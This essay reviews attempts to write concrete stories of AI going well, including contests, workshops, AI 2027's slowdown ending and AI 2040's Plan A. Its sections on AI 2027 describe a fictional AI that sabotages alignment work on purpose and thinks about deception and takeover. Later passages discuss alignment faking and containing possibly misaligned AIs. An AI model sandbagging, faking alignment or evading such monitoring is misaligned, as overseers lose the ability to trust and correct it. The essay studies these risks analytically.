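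Yass made some smaller admissions about the entry too. In it, a convention needs only a week of relaxed discussion to agree on how to combine everybody's preferences. He called this a "hand-wavey" prophecy, which he hoped would fulfil itself. Misfiring drone interceptors also kill 593 birds, though he didn't really expect more than ten such accidents. The number looks like a forecast, and readers couldn't tell from the entry that it was partly a joke.

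On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine a World*, Yass said he had "no concrete ideas" about how the story's version of mind uploading would work, because nobody could know that yet. That is a fair answer, since the uploading happens after people have solved alignment. The mask brain matters much more because it could stop them from solving it.

Michael Vassar, whose team won a third prize, was blunter about his own entry. In another episode of *Imagine a World*, he called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it carefully enough to survive. His best guess was that AGI would come much more slowly and people would survive for that reason. The contest required AGI by 2040, so he wrote a story he thought very unlikely.

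In Jackson Wagner's entry, governments adopt prediction markets and other new decision-making methods, the reforms spread from country to country, and a wiser world then agrees on a plan for safe superintelligence. Wagner recommended the entry, along with several rivals, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. He later admitted in the forum discussion that the story makes reform seem effortless when it is really a long shot. Under Kokotajlo's rule, this isn't cheating, since reform is something people can do. But the story makes the reformers' victory look inevitable, and a reader who wanted to bring it about would need to know how they won.

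Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many entries were about giant corporations and the climate. Most were not gloomy about alignment, and he thought many entrants didn't realise it was difficult. The institute's first question was about AI safety, yet some of the people who answered saw no great problem there. Someone can respond to a prompt with 250 words about a step without solving anything, and it takes a knowledgeable reader to notice.

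### Five stages, with a forecast after each

Eli Lifland and Charlie Griffin gave the referee's job to the other participants. At their 2024 workshop, each person wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. Participants then reviewed, discussed and revised the scenarios in groups of three. To guide the discussion, they imagined they had watched one person's story come true up to a certain stage, then asked when they would expect superintelligence, how likely humans would be to lose power, and how likely a good future would be.

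This separates two kinds of doubt. Suppose Ana gives a good future a 20% chance, and Ben's story has the United States and China agree on inspections at stage 3. After stages 1 and 2, Ana would still say 20%. After stage 3 she would say 60%. She evidently thinks the agreement would help a great deal, so any argument about whether inspections are useful would waste their time. Her numbers also limit how likely she can think the first three stages are. If S stands for those stages and G for a good future, then

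P(G) ≥ P(S) × P(G, given S),

so P(S) can be at most 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 33%. If Ana had stayed at 20% after stage 3, Ben would know that she thinks the agreement makes little difference, and he would need to defend the mechanism instead.

Twenty-three people filled in the feedback survey, and nearly all called the workshop a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop had helped mainly by getting people to do something they already wanted to do. Six participants agreed to share their scenarios, three of them anonymously.

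Romeo Dean and a co-organiser ran a modified, six-hour version for a student group. They removed the estimates of superintelligence and doom and thought this improved the exercise. Their judgement counts against the example of Ana and Ben. Perhaps few people can say what they would believe if four stages of someone else's story came true, and a number they invent on the spot may not show where they disagree.

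In place of the estimates, the students forecast how AI would score on seven benchmarks by 31 January 2025. Dean's co-organiser wrote afterwards that they should have used about three benchmarks or allowed much more time. The forecasts were easy to check, and students would learn within months if they had done badly. But correctly forecasting how many programming problems an AI can solve doesn't show whether a treaty will hold.

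The forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried a different order in their AI Pathways project. The organisers began with four scenarios set in 2030, then held a forecasting workshop with about 20 people. An average of five or six answered each question. This order spares people from judging their own stories. But with so few forecasters per question, one person's odd view can shift the result a good deal, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative.

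### Talks about life after AGI

The computer scientist David Duvenaud and three colleagues took a more traditional approach on 14 July 2025, when they held a workshop called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria alongside a machine learning conference. Researchers and policy experts gave talks about what might happen once AGI exists. *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, a summary from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, lists 13 talks, ten of which lasted eight minutes or less. Beatrice Erkers had five minutes to present two futures, one in which countries cooperate to limit AI agents and one built on decentralised technology.

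Joe Carlsmith, who had more time, asked whether good actors can compete with "locusts", which want to use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records that he distinguished two disadvantages of alignment. One is the extra time and money needed to build and deploy an aligned AI. The other comes from the values themselves, for instance when a moral rule forbids the winning move. Any success story has to overcome this obstacle, but describing the obstacle doesn't yet provide a story.

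Two other speakers came closer to a testable claim. Morgan MacInnes argued that competition over technology sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell, speaking next, used evolutionary game theory to reply that if only two states are competing, there is a stable outcome in which citizens keep their welfare. The two-state condition is specific enough for a critic to ask whether the world will meet it, or what happens when a third state joins the competition.

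Duvenaud later wished that he and his colleagues had asked the speakers for "more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones". He thought experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculating looks amateurish. He also thought precise hypotheses would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the field's thinking is. In his view, nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for the world to keep respecting human interests after AGI, and the best plan was still, more or less, to ask the AI what to do and hope that property rights hold.

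The verdict is one organiser's opinion, but a later survey of written work found a similar gap. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) concludes that positive visions tend to describe the outcome and skip the dangerous transition to it. For example, one group of visions relies on AI making everyone so rich that people gain more from cooperation than from conflict. The survey asks what would prevent a last scramble for power before that wealth arrives.

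Duvenaud had hoped the workshop would make people realise that there was no plan, but worried it would suggest that the experts had the problem under control. The next workshop, held in San Diego on 3 December 2025, gave some support to that worry. One of its organisers had the impression that people became less gloomy mainly from seeing others work on the problem, and gloomier mainly from thinking about it themselves. If that is right, such a workshop can reassure people even if nobody there has a concrete story of how AI could go well.

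*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* listed "lightly moderated" group discussions as well as talks. One talk, by Deger Turan of Metaculus, was titled "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control", which is a bad outcome. The same organiser said that nobody had a good answer to how the world could be nice for humans after AGI, but that people were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the question. An attendee found little specific discussion of economics and politics, and thought this was mostly because it is nobody's job to work on them.

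The meeting did produce one specific point, that a universal basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive. Somebody objected online that after superintelligence even 1% of the AI companies would pay for it. By a rough calculation, both can be right. Ten dollars a day for eight billion people comes to about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would take less than 3%. The organiser replied that the difficulty lies between now and then, when the world would need huge taxes, huge growth or both, and the people who need the money may have little power to insist on it. An optimist who says "AI will make everyone rich" could start by describing how that period would go.

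A third workshop, lasting two days instead of one, was due in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* includes the question of what good stable states people might hope to reach, and lists a talk by Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future". The talk's title is closer to a success story than anything on the two earlier programmes. The announcement otherwise describes themes and speakers much as before, with no request for speakers to bring a precise hypothesis.

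The Foresight Institute, a separate nonprofit, planned a bigger change for a 2026 workshop in Seoul. *After AGI* schedules the morning for "what needs to be true" for powerful AI to benefit everyone, and the afternoon for the vision itself. About 50 researchers then vote on how urgent, tractable and neglected each direction is, and the institute publishes a map of the gaps. A list of necessary conditions is a useful start on a path to that vision, but people can vote that a condition is urgent without knowing who would bring it about.

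### Writing a policy into a story

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenged people who already have a policy proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer should ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever serves its interests best, given what the others are doing. If two countries in a story sign a treaty while both still have a strong reason to cheat, the writer has to address the cheating.

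Some proposals fail almost immediately. Somebody who calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may find that they had little in mind beyond the idea that democracy is good. Somebody who wants to beat China to AGI has to say what America does with its lead during the year before China catches up. Laws that make AI companies liable for harm may prevent some risky releases early on, but they do little to settle what an American company does when it isn't sure that its most powerful system is aligned and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

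The group's best example comes from writing its own scenario, in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While working on it, the writers realised that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they also changed their real policy priorities. This is only one case, reported by the people who recommend the method. Still, putting events in order led the writers to a missing step that "the two countries agree to pause" had hidden.

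Neither of the group's questions is foolproof. A reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act from ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives could be badly wrong. The group accepts that people don't always act in their own interest, but wants the writer to explain why when they don't. It also admits that stories handle uncertainty poorly, because a scenario follows one course of events and readers can't easily tell which details matter or how confident the writer is in each.

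A plausible story about a policy also doesn't make the policy good. The group compares the story to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which every bidder should submit but which doesn't win the contract. But the proposal has no equivalent of the client who reads the blueprints. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked where people should submit their scenarios, and to whom. The group recommends outside reviewers, but a think tank that tests its own policy can choose friendly ones or skip them.

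The British government's science office, GO-Science, instead gives officials futures that are already written. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* contains five, built from six major uncertainties, and deliberately leaves out anything the British government might do. Officials can then add a policy to each future and work out what changes. Because they didn't write the futures themselves, they have less opportunity to assume favourable conditions.

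### Which features made claims checkable?

| Exercise | Prompt | What forced detail | Who checked | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes workshop (2021) | Write a plausible history of the future | Challenges from readers, then revision | Other participants, later anyone who commented | Stories in an open collection |
| Worldbuilding contest (2022) | Describe a good 2045 with AGI | Fixed end state, yearly timeline, 14 questions | The public, then the organisers | 144 entries, 20 finalists |
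| Scenario forecasting workshop (2024) | Say what happens between now and superintelligence | Five stages, forecasts after each | Groups of three | Scenarios, six of them shared |
| Workshops on life after AGI (July and December 2025) | Discuss what the world could look like after AGI | Little beyond questions and replies | Audience and other speakers | Talks and discussions |
| Scenario testing of policy (2025) | Write a plausible future in which your policy helps | "What happens next?" and the equilibrium test | The writer and any outside reviewers | A revised policy, or a reason to drop it |

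The most useful features were fairly simple. When readers could ask "why and how?" and then see a new draft, they had a chance to get the writer to explain a mechanism. Numbered stages let readers say where their own forecast would change. Patell's reply to MacInnes stated a condition that others could examine. The benchmark questions produced the most checkable claims, because they had a closing date and an answer anyone could look up, but they were about AI's capabilities rather than how AI would go well.

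The day-in-the-life stories, the artworks and the public's feedback made the worlds of 2045 vivid without making them easier to test. The contest's timelines had dates and figures, so a reader can check in 2031 whether an entry's events for that year took place. But the institute had told entrants that they weren't making predictions, so an author isn't wrong if those events don't happen.

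## Where do the most detailed success stories become vague?

Some writers have gone well beyond a contest entry. They have followed one story through years of imagined history, or stayed with a single hard step, and most of them knew the usual objections before they began. Their stories still turn vague in places, and four questions find most of those places:

- How do people align the AI, and how do they check that they have?
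- Why do rivals hold back in the meantime?
- Who holds power afterwards?
- What protects people's interests once nobody needs their labour?

The question about labour is less familiar than the others. Governments have had to care about their people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do the work and the fighting, that reason disappears, and a success story has to include another reason for governments to care.

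### Karnofsky's case for luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already written two success stories in which a leading AI company and a monitoring body make many good choices. In 2023 he asked what would happen if people did much less. He supposed that the small field working on AI's threat to human survival hardly grew and had no surprising ideas. He argued, against Yudkowsky, that humanity would still have more than a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI, an outcome he called "success without dignity".

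Karnofsky's story has two stages. In the first, a company trains an AI of roughly human ability, and the AI turns out to be safe. He thought this could happen because a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human text may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for. A little more training might then make it act on that concept. Simple checks would help, such as training other AIs to argue that the new one is dangerous and having people examine a sample of the arguments in depth.

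In the second stage, safe AIs greatly outnumber unsafe ones, and the world changes in one of three ways before somebody builds a more dangerous one. Researchers may find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as AIs get smarter. They may demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. Or something else may happen, such as AIs becoming so good at repairing security holes that people can contain even very capable systems.

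Karnofsky gave a mechanism for the first stage and said what would weaken it. He thought the danger would grow if developers relied more on rewarding AIs for the results of long tasks, without supervising each step. The leading models of early 2023 had received very little of this training, which he counted as good news but guessed wouldn't last. Such training is now a large part of how companies build their best models, so one of the favourable conditions in his story has gone, although he had allowed for that in his odds.

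The second stage is a list of possible ways out, one of which is "something else." That would be a serious fault in a plan, but Karnofsky was arguing that doom is not nearly certain, so he needed only some chance that one of them would work. He considered three common reasons for thinking his picture hopeless: AI might surpass human ability too quickly, even human-level AI might need dangerous ambitions to be useful, and a few misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. He gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. If each had a 40% chance, independently of the others, the chance that all three are wrong would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. To bring that down to 1%, a critic would have to be nearly 80% sure of each.

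Karnofsky wrote only about avoiding a takeover, so he didn't discuss who would control the safe AIs or what would happen to people without work. He also acknowledged that many readers would find his picture vague and wishful.

### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, is one story with two endings. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, is doing much of the company's research. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. This would make sense if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to do those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal workings also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to.

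Worried researchers write a memo, a whistleblower leaks it, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to go on using Agent-4. In one ending the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue, and eventually everyone dies. In the other it slows down. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025) outlines what happens then:

1. The government brings the country's AI computing power together, and outside researchers join OpenBrain's alignment work.
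2. The company switches to AI designs that reason in text people can read, which lets the researchers catch misalignment as it emerges.
3. They build a superintelligence that is aligned with the committee.
4. The superintelligence advises the committee, which eventually releases it to the public, and the economy grows rapidly.
5. China's AI is also superintelligent by now, but it is misaligned and less capable. The United States makes a deal with it, offering resources in space in return for its cooperation.

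The discovery of the sabotage is the most concrete part of the story, which specifies who noticed what and why that pointed to Agent-4. But *AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch such scheming, since Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at the relevant work. So the story depends on luck before its two endings diverge.

After that, the story depends most on step 2. Readable reasoning helps only if it actually produces the AI's behaviour and people can follow it. Both conditions get harder to meet as the AI gets smarter. OpenBrain also starts with perhaps ten human alignment researchers and many copies of Agent-3, which can't reliably tell a good solution from one that merely looks good. Outside experts add more human judgement, but they would still have to evaluate work by systems far more capable than they are, and the outline doesn't explain how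 they do it.

DeepCent does not hold back. OpenBrain can slow down because it gets more computing power, and the danger from China's AI ends with a bargain between a superintelligence that people can trust and one they can't. All the later steps therefore depend on step 3.

The authors describe the ending as muddling through, with the help of luck, intense technical effort and "virtuous people winning power struggles". That last phrase doesn't explain why the virtuous people win. In the story, a committee of about ten people commands an obedient superintelligence. A majority of them could presumably keep that power for themselves, but they choose not to.

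None of this would surprise the authors, who warned readers that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and is not a plan they recommend. One of their aims was to draw criticism from people more optimistic than themselves, and they offered prizes for alternative scenarios. They thought Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and asked both companies to sketch what they had in mind, perhaps in ten pages.

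A reader asked for an ending that the group would endorse, and one of the authors replied that they had tried to write one. In it, both leading projects stop after finding clear evidence of misalignment. The two governments sign a treaty that limits computing power, and the best researchers spend one to twenty years on alignment. Then, "somehow", the project gets good governance. Finally, people align an AI with the interests of humanity as a whole, through a process in which a large share of humanity has a vote. The author said this had been hard to write "in a way that felt realistic", unlike the ending the group already had, which was believable but not what it wanted.

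### Taking on one part of the problem

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on giving AIs safe motivations deals only with the question of alignment. His proposal has four parts:

1. Developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, meaning situations in which it has no real opportunity to escape human control.
2. They make sure that it isn't faking, that is, behaving well in order to mislead them about what it would do elsewhere.
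3. They study how AIs carry behaviour over from one kind of situation to another, until they have good grounds to expect that this AI will go on following instructions when it does have such an opportunity.
4. They give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

Shah dealt with the third step in 2021 by "assuming perfect generalisation". Carlsmith proposes to justify that assumption with experiments on how AIs behave and tools that make their thinking easier to inspect. The order of the steps matters because an AI that is trying to fool its developers will spoil the evidence they need for the third step.

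Like Larch, the developers can't check their expectation by giving the AI a chance to do serious harm. Step 3 depends on research results nobody has yet, and "until they have good grounds" leaves unclear how much evidence would be enough. A reader can at least see exactly where the difficulty lies. Success would also leave the question of power unresolved, because whoever writes the instructions in step 4 would have an obedient and very capable AI.

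The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme starts instead with the kind of society people might want. Beatrice Erkers presented its two pathways at the July 2025 workshop, one in which AI remains a tool and one in which technology is decentralised.

Alignment is easier in a world where AIs are only tools, since a system that only answers questions has fewer chances to pursue a goal of its own. But a company whose AI runs the factory will often beat one whose AI advises the manager, so anyone telling this kind of story has to explain who prevents companies from taking the small step from advice to control, in every country, for decades. A decentralised world is attractive because nobody holds much power, but it has more developers to restrain. If a thousand groups can build a dangerous system and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does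 is 63%.

### The deal at the centre of AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the kind of ending it had been unable to write the year before. The report runs to about 90 pages, with more than a dozen supplements. *AI 2040* recommends a course of action called Plan A but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. It does predict what would happen if they did.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains the rule its authors followed: America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and will try to thwart America if they would benefit. This is close to the rule Kokotajlo had wanted for the worldbuilding contest. Under this rule, "no president would do that" is not an objection to the story, though it may be an objection to the plan. The authors don't expect governments to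 adopt the plan. They subtitled it "The least bad plan we currently know of", which Hamamoto, in *AI 2040 forecast explained*, calls a less than confident slogan. Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and discussed why on a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security.

| Period | What happens | What is supposed to make it possible |
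|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race | Alarming incidents frighten both, and China prefers a tie to losing |
| Around 2030 | Nearly all AI chips go to data centres that the other side can inspect | Few companies make the chips, and large data centres are hard to hide |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger AIs, up to a limit that both countries raise together | Inspectors watch the data centres, and all AI research is public |
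| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of the best human minds | The countries stop raising the limit |
| Late 2030s | Vast numbers of AIs work on alignment | People keep them locked in and watch them |
| 2040 | People hand some powers of government to AIs, and superintelligence follows | Researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned |

Thomas Larsen, the first author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

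The deal is by far the best-explained part. China is behind, so an enforced tie is better for it than the race. Neither country has to trust the other. Inspectors locate existing chips through customer records and electricity use, and the authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them. Inspectors at the factories track new chips, and monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to develop, shows what the chips are doing. Each side also deliberately leaves its data centres open to destruction by the other, as a deterrent.

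The paper calculates that a secret Chinese project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. One reader was baffled that the project would need ten years or more to do one year's work, since the deal takes effect only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

Progress depends on both chips and ideas. If only chips mattered, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need about 67 years to do what all of them could do in one (1 ÷ 0.015). But under Plan A the project can read everybody else's ideas, so the estimate depends on how far better ideas can make up for missing chips. There is a model of this, so the step isn't vague, but it depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

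Open research raises a similar problem. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A the most comprehensive vision of its kind and describes open research as the plan's "beating heart", because governments need to understand the research to decide what to allow. A critic on LessWrong feared that someone would publish a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspecting large data centres useless.

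Under the plan, regulators would steer companies towards using more chips and away from finding cleverer methods. Companies would also have less reason to look for such methods if they couldn't keep them secret. The critic replied that Google gave away the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without being required to. This disagreement matters because if researchers mostly publish for credit, openness will do little to slow them down, and the plan will depend on the regulators.

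Another critic answered the story with a different scene. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics then notice that the model also seems smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. They write to the American regulator, which is also receiving complaints about a biased European model, a persuasive Brazilian one and a data centre that harms fish. The limit rises even though nobody breaks the deal. "Both countries raise the limit together" leaves unclear how to decide whether a particular model has exceeded it.

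Some readers also complained that the plan doesn't go far enough. One asked why the two governments, if they have the will for all this, don't dismantle the chip industry altogether. One author granted that this might be as good or better, but described how it could fail. In that scenario, by 2040 people have learned to live without computers, talks about restarting AI safely drag on, and a secret project with perhaps 100,000 chips is a few years from fully automating AI research. Superintelligence would probably follow within a few years of that. Because the world would have so little other AI, the project would give its owner a much bigger advantage than it would under Plan A.

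Larsen (2026) complains in *Plan A* that competing proposals are harder to assess because nobody has worked them out in as much depth. He has a point. The critic could invent the Indian regulator because *Plan A* specifies who inspects what. Larsen would like to see many competing scenarios, including concrete versions of plans that might be as good as his.

### Where does the political will come from?

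The story assumes that America is wise. That is enough to start the plan, but the plan takes more than ten years, and a wise president leaves office within eight. The proposed mechanism for the 2030s is that AI systems with an excellent forecasting record advise voters, politicians and the press, who can then see which policies will work.

It is odd for voters in this story to rely on AIs to judge policies for containing the most capable AIs. Those AIs are locked up because they may not be trustworthy, and the ones advising voters are similar systems. A forecaster's record helps, since anybody can check whether last year's predictions came true. But it helps least with the most important advice, such as when to stop locking the AIs up, because nobody has a record of forecasting that.

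A reader commenting on the launch of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* found another gap. In the story, American voters are alarmed about AI and presidential candidates compete with increasingly dramatic proposals, yet the government never takes over the AI companies. The reader thought a takeover would be the obvious winning proposal, and doubted that a government that believed in the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands.

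A consultant paid by the group to criticise drafts made a related objection, that AI 2040 treats a race with China as the default. The consultant expects AI to cause so much trouble at home that both governments will become cautious for their own reasons, and thinks a treaty built on existing domestic laws would be sturdier than one imposed from the top. If that is right, the best-explained part of AI 2040 may solve the wrong problem, and most of the work would be in the political questions it assumes are resolved.

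### Tens of billions of years of research

Once development pauses, the story returns to using AI to help align AI. The AIs doing this research may themselves be misaligned, so the story relies on security in the meantime. People keep the AIs in guarded data centres, other AIs and human staff monitor them, and testers keep looking for weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten states that none of this would contain a true superintelligence, so nobody in the story builds one yet.

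Each step has a cause until the AIs put in tens of billions of researcher-years and people "come out with something actually trustworthy". In the best case, this would be a new kind of AI, more mathematical than today's, that researchers can prove things about.

The amount of work doesn't explain how alignment would be solved. More work would be enough if alignment were like searching a field for a lost ring, where more searchers find it sooner and everyone recognises it. But the research may look right and be wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues feared, and a billion AIs trained in similar ways may all miss the same mistakes. Confining the AIs prevents escape and some kinds of sabotage, but it doesn't correct mistakes in their research. Plan A does give people years to look for those mistakes, which is a real improvement on Larch's months.

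A supplement, the alignment roadmap, goes into more detail. Its plan is to build AIs just capable enough to take over AI research and the related safety work, and then hand that work over to them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's attempt to restate the argument, calls the explanation for stopping at that level of capability "pretty fuzzy".

In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, one of its authors made a larger concession. The story's later chapters need AIs that are good at philosophy, because people will rely on them to settle questions of value whose answers can't be tested. The author agreed that this may be very difficult to achieve and won't necessarily happen by default, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. The group's fullest treatment of the problem is in the roadmap, which they wrote for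 a different plan with much less time to spare. *AI 2040* is the most detailed success story available, but it relies on that other plan for the step that determines everything after 2040.

### Who rules after 2040?

AI 2040 does have a definite answer about power. People hand what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government to an aligned AI and keep the policy layer. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday decisions, but the AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses if somebody attempts a coup or orders a launch for no reason. The argument is that the remaining dangers, such as war or a broken treaty, come from people, and that AIs are safer guardians once they are trustworthy.

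The two layers are easy to tell apart in the case of missiles, but harder when a government wants to raise a private army, close the courts or switch off the guardian. Whoever decides which layer such a decision belongs to has the final say. If that is the AI, people have given it control over more than the missiles.

The handover also comes very soon. Alignment has become a science by the 2038 chapter, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handover takes place in 2040. The group's consultant thought most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change in two years, and couldn't tell whether the authors wanted this speed or thought nothing slower was feasible. Anyone deciding whether to support the plan would want to know whether the handover is the authors' ideal or the best they thought they could get, but a story that mixes recommendations with predictions leaves this unclear,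 however detailed it is. The consultant had advised the authors to remove every date after the deal. Alexander says that the jump to superintelligence in 2040 is there for the narrative, and that if the AIs ask for time until 2100, they should get it.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects to rule by a benevolent AI as well as to the speed of the transition. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and was struck by how many people there regard such rule as one of the better outcomes. She found it hard to learn what it would look like in practice, and names AI 2040 as the most concrete account. She asks how anyone could establish that such an AI is benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would get to agree to it.

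Her question about benevolence is the alignment question again, and AI 2040 only partly answers it. Her question about consent would remain even if researchers could prove that the AIs were aligned. The plan lets two countries vote on the rules of AI development. The other countries, where roughly four-fifths of humanity lives, join as observers in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes their inclusion as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary.

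People who reject a handover also need to describe a path. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad. He thinks the AI companies know how unwelcome a handover would be but have nothing better, so they talk about doing "something democratic" and hope to work it out later. Dario Amodei has said that neither he nor Anthropic supports a handover, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and his colleagues' statements suggest otherwise. A referee could set aside whether Amodei is sincere and ask him about one example. If a superintelligent adviser and an elected government disagree about something important in 2040, who gets their way, and what makes the other side accept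 it?

### Eight per cent in work

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in AI 2040, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, while the economy roughly doubles every year. Everyone else lives on a citizen's dividend tied to the production of computing power. It starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after allowing for falling prices.

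For today's population of about 340 million, that would come to some $540 trillion a year, well over 15 times what the American economy produces now. The figures rest on assumptions about growth that economists can dispute, and they show only that the country could afford the dividend, not why it would keep paying it. The recipients can't strike, since they have no jobs, and an army of machines wouldn't need them as soldiers. They can still vote in the 2030s, which gives them more protection than the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where the public depends on the goodwill of a committee. But for as long as most people have been able to vote, elections have worked alongside those other kinds of pressure, and nobody knows how well they would work alone.

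After 2040, the guarantee is the aligned AI. It would presumably stop a president who tried to cancel elections or the dividend, if that counts as sovereignty rather than policy. The fourth question then has the same answer as the first. In most societies, people who lose one kind of protection can fall back on another. Workers with a bad government may still have a union, a court or a border to cross. In this story, almost every protection eventually depends on whether the research of the late 2030s was right. By comparison, the usual plan, which David Duvenaud summarizes as asking the AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold, has at least two parts that could fail separately.

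Teslo's remaining worry, which no dividend addresses, is that she sees hardly any satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another. The authors could fairly reply that they were trying to show how humanity could survive to 2040, and that people with $1.6 million a year will find things to do. Many retired people do, but they can usually look back on decades of being needed, which a child born in 2035 could not.

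## Can detail make a story more convincing and less likely to be true?

*AI 2040* will almost certainly not come true as written, partly because it is so detailed. Each date, treaty term and percentage is one more thing that could turn out differently. By the conjunction rule, the chance that two things both happen is never higher than the chance of either one.

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a story says that Congress passes a licensing law for AI, and we add that it does so in 2028. Every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one, so the longer story can't be more likely. It is less likely unless the law, if passed at all, was certain to pass in 2028.

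A less probable claim can still be the more useful one. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the example of an inflation forecast. "Between 3% and 12%" is more likely to be right than "between 6% and 9%", but the narrower range may be more useful to somebody setting a budget. Adding detail is reasonable as long as people notice that it makes the claim less likely to be right. Carla noticed this when Mina made her name a year and a death toll, and she cut her confidence from 90% to 50%, whereas many people would have become more confident.

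### Linda, a flood and a diplomatic crisis

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

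The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so the researchers tried "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" on another group. Of that group, 57% still rated the feminist version as more likely. In a group that chose which statement to bet on, 56% made the same mistake. So did 36% of 64 graduate students who had all taken several statistics courses.

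Linda's story has no plot, so two other experiments are closer to stories about AI. In April 1982, the researchers asked 245 students about the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. Their average was 3.1%, even though the first question already included floods caused by earthquakes in California.

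That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered similar questions. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

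Each forecaster saw only one question, so none contradicted themselves. The group with the bare question apparently hadn't thought of Poland, or hadn't thought of it enough. In related problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a cause makes an event seem more likely if the cause explains the event well, is fairly likely itself, and doesn't come to mind unprompted. A good success story contains many such causes. A listener may be unconvinced by "AI goes well by 2050" but accept "an accident in 2028 frightens Washington and Beijing into a treaty, and AI goes well by 2050."

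The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. The story about Poland may have misled people or reminded them of a real danger the other group overlooked. Similarly, someone who finds a detailed success story surprisingly plausible can either lower their estimate for the story or decide they had been too gloomy about the outcome.

Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* used the Istanbul result to warn readers about futurists who add many details to their predictions. He later spent much of November 2021 asking Shah for more detail. This was consistent with his warning, because he wanted the details so that he could attack them, whereas the futurist's audience just enjoys them.

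The researchers designed their problems to produce mistakes, so the results don't show how common these mistakes are in ordinary life. They also found that changing the question reduced the mistakes. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group a higher figure. That fell to 25% when they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, and to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

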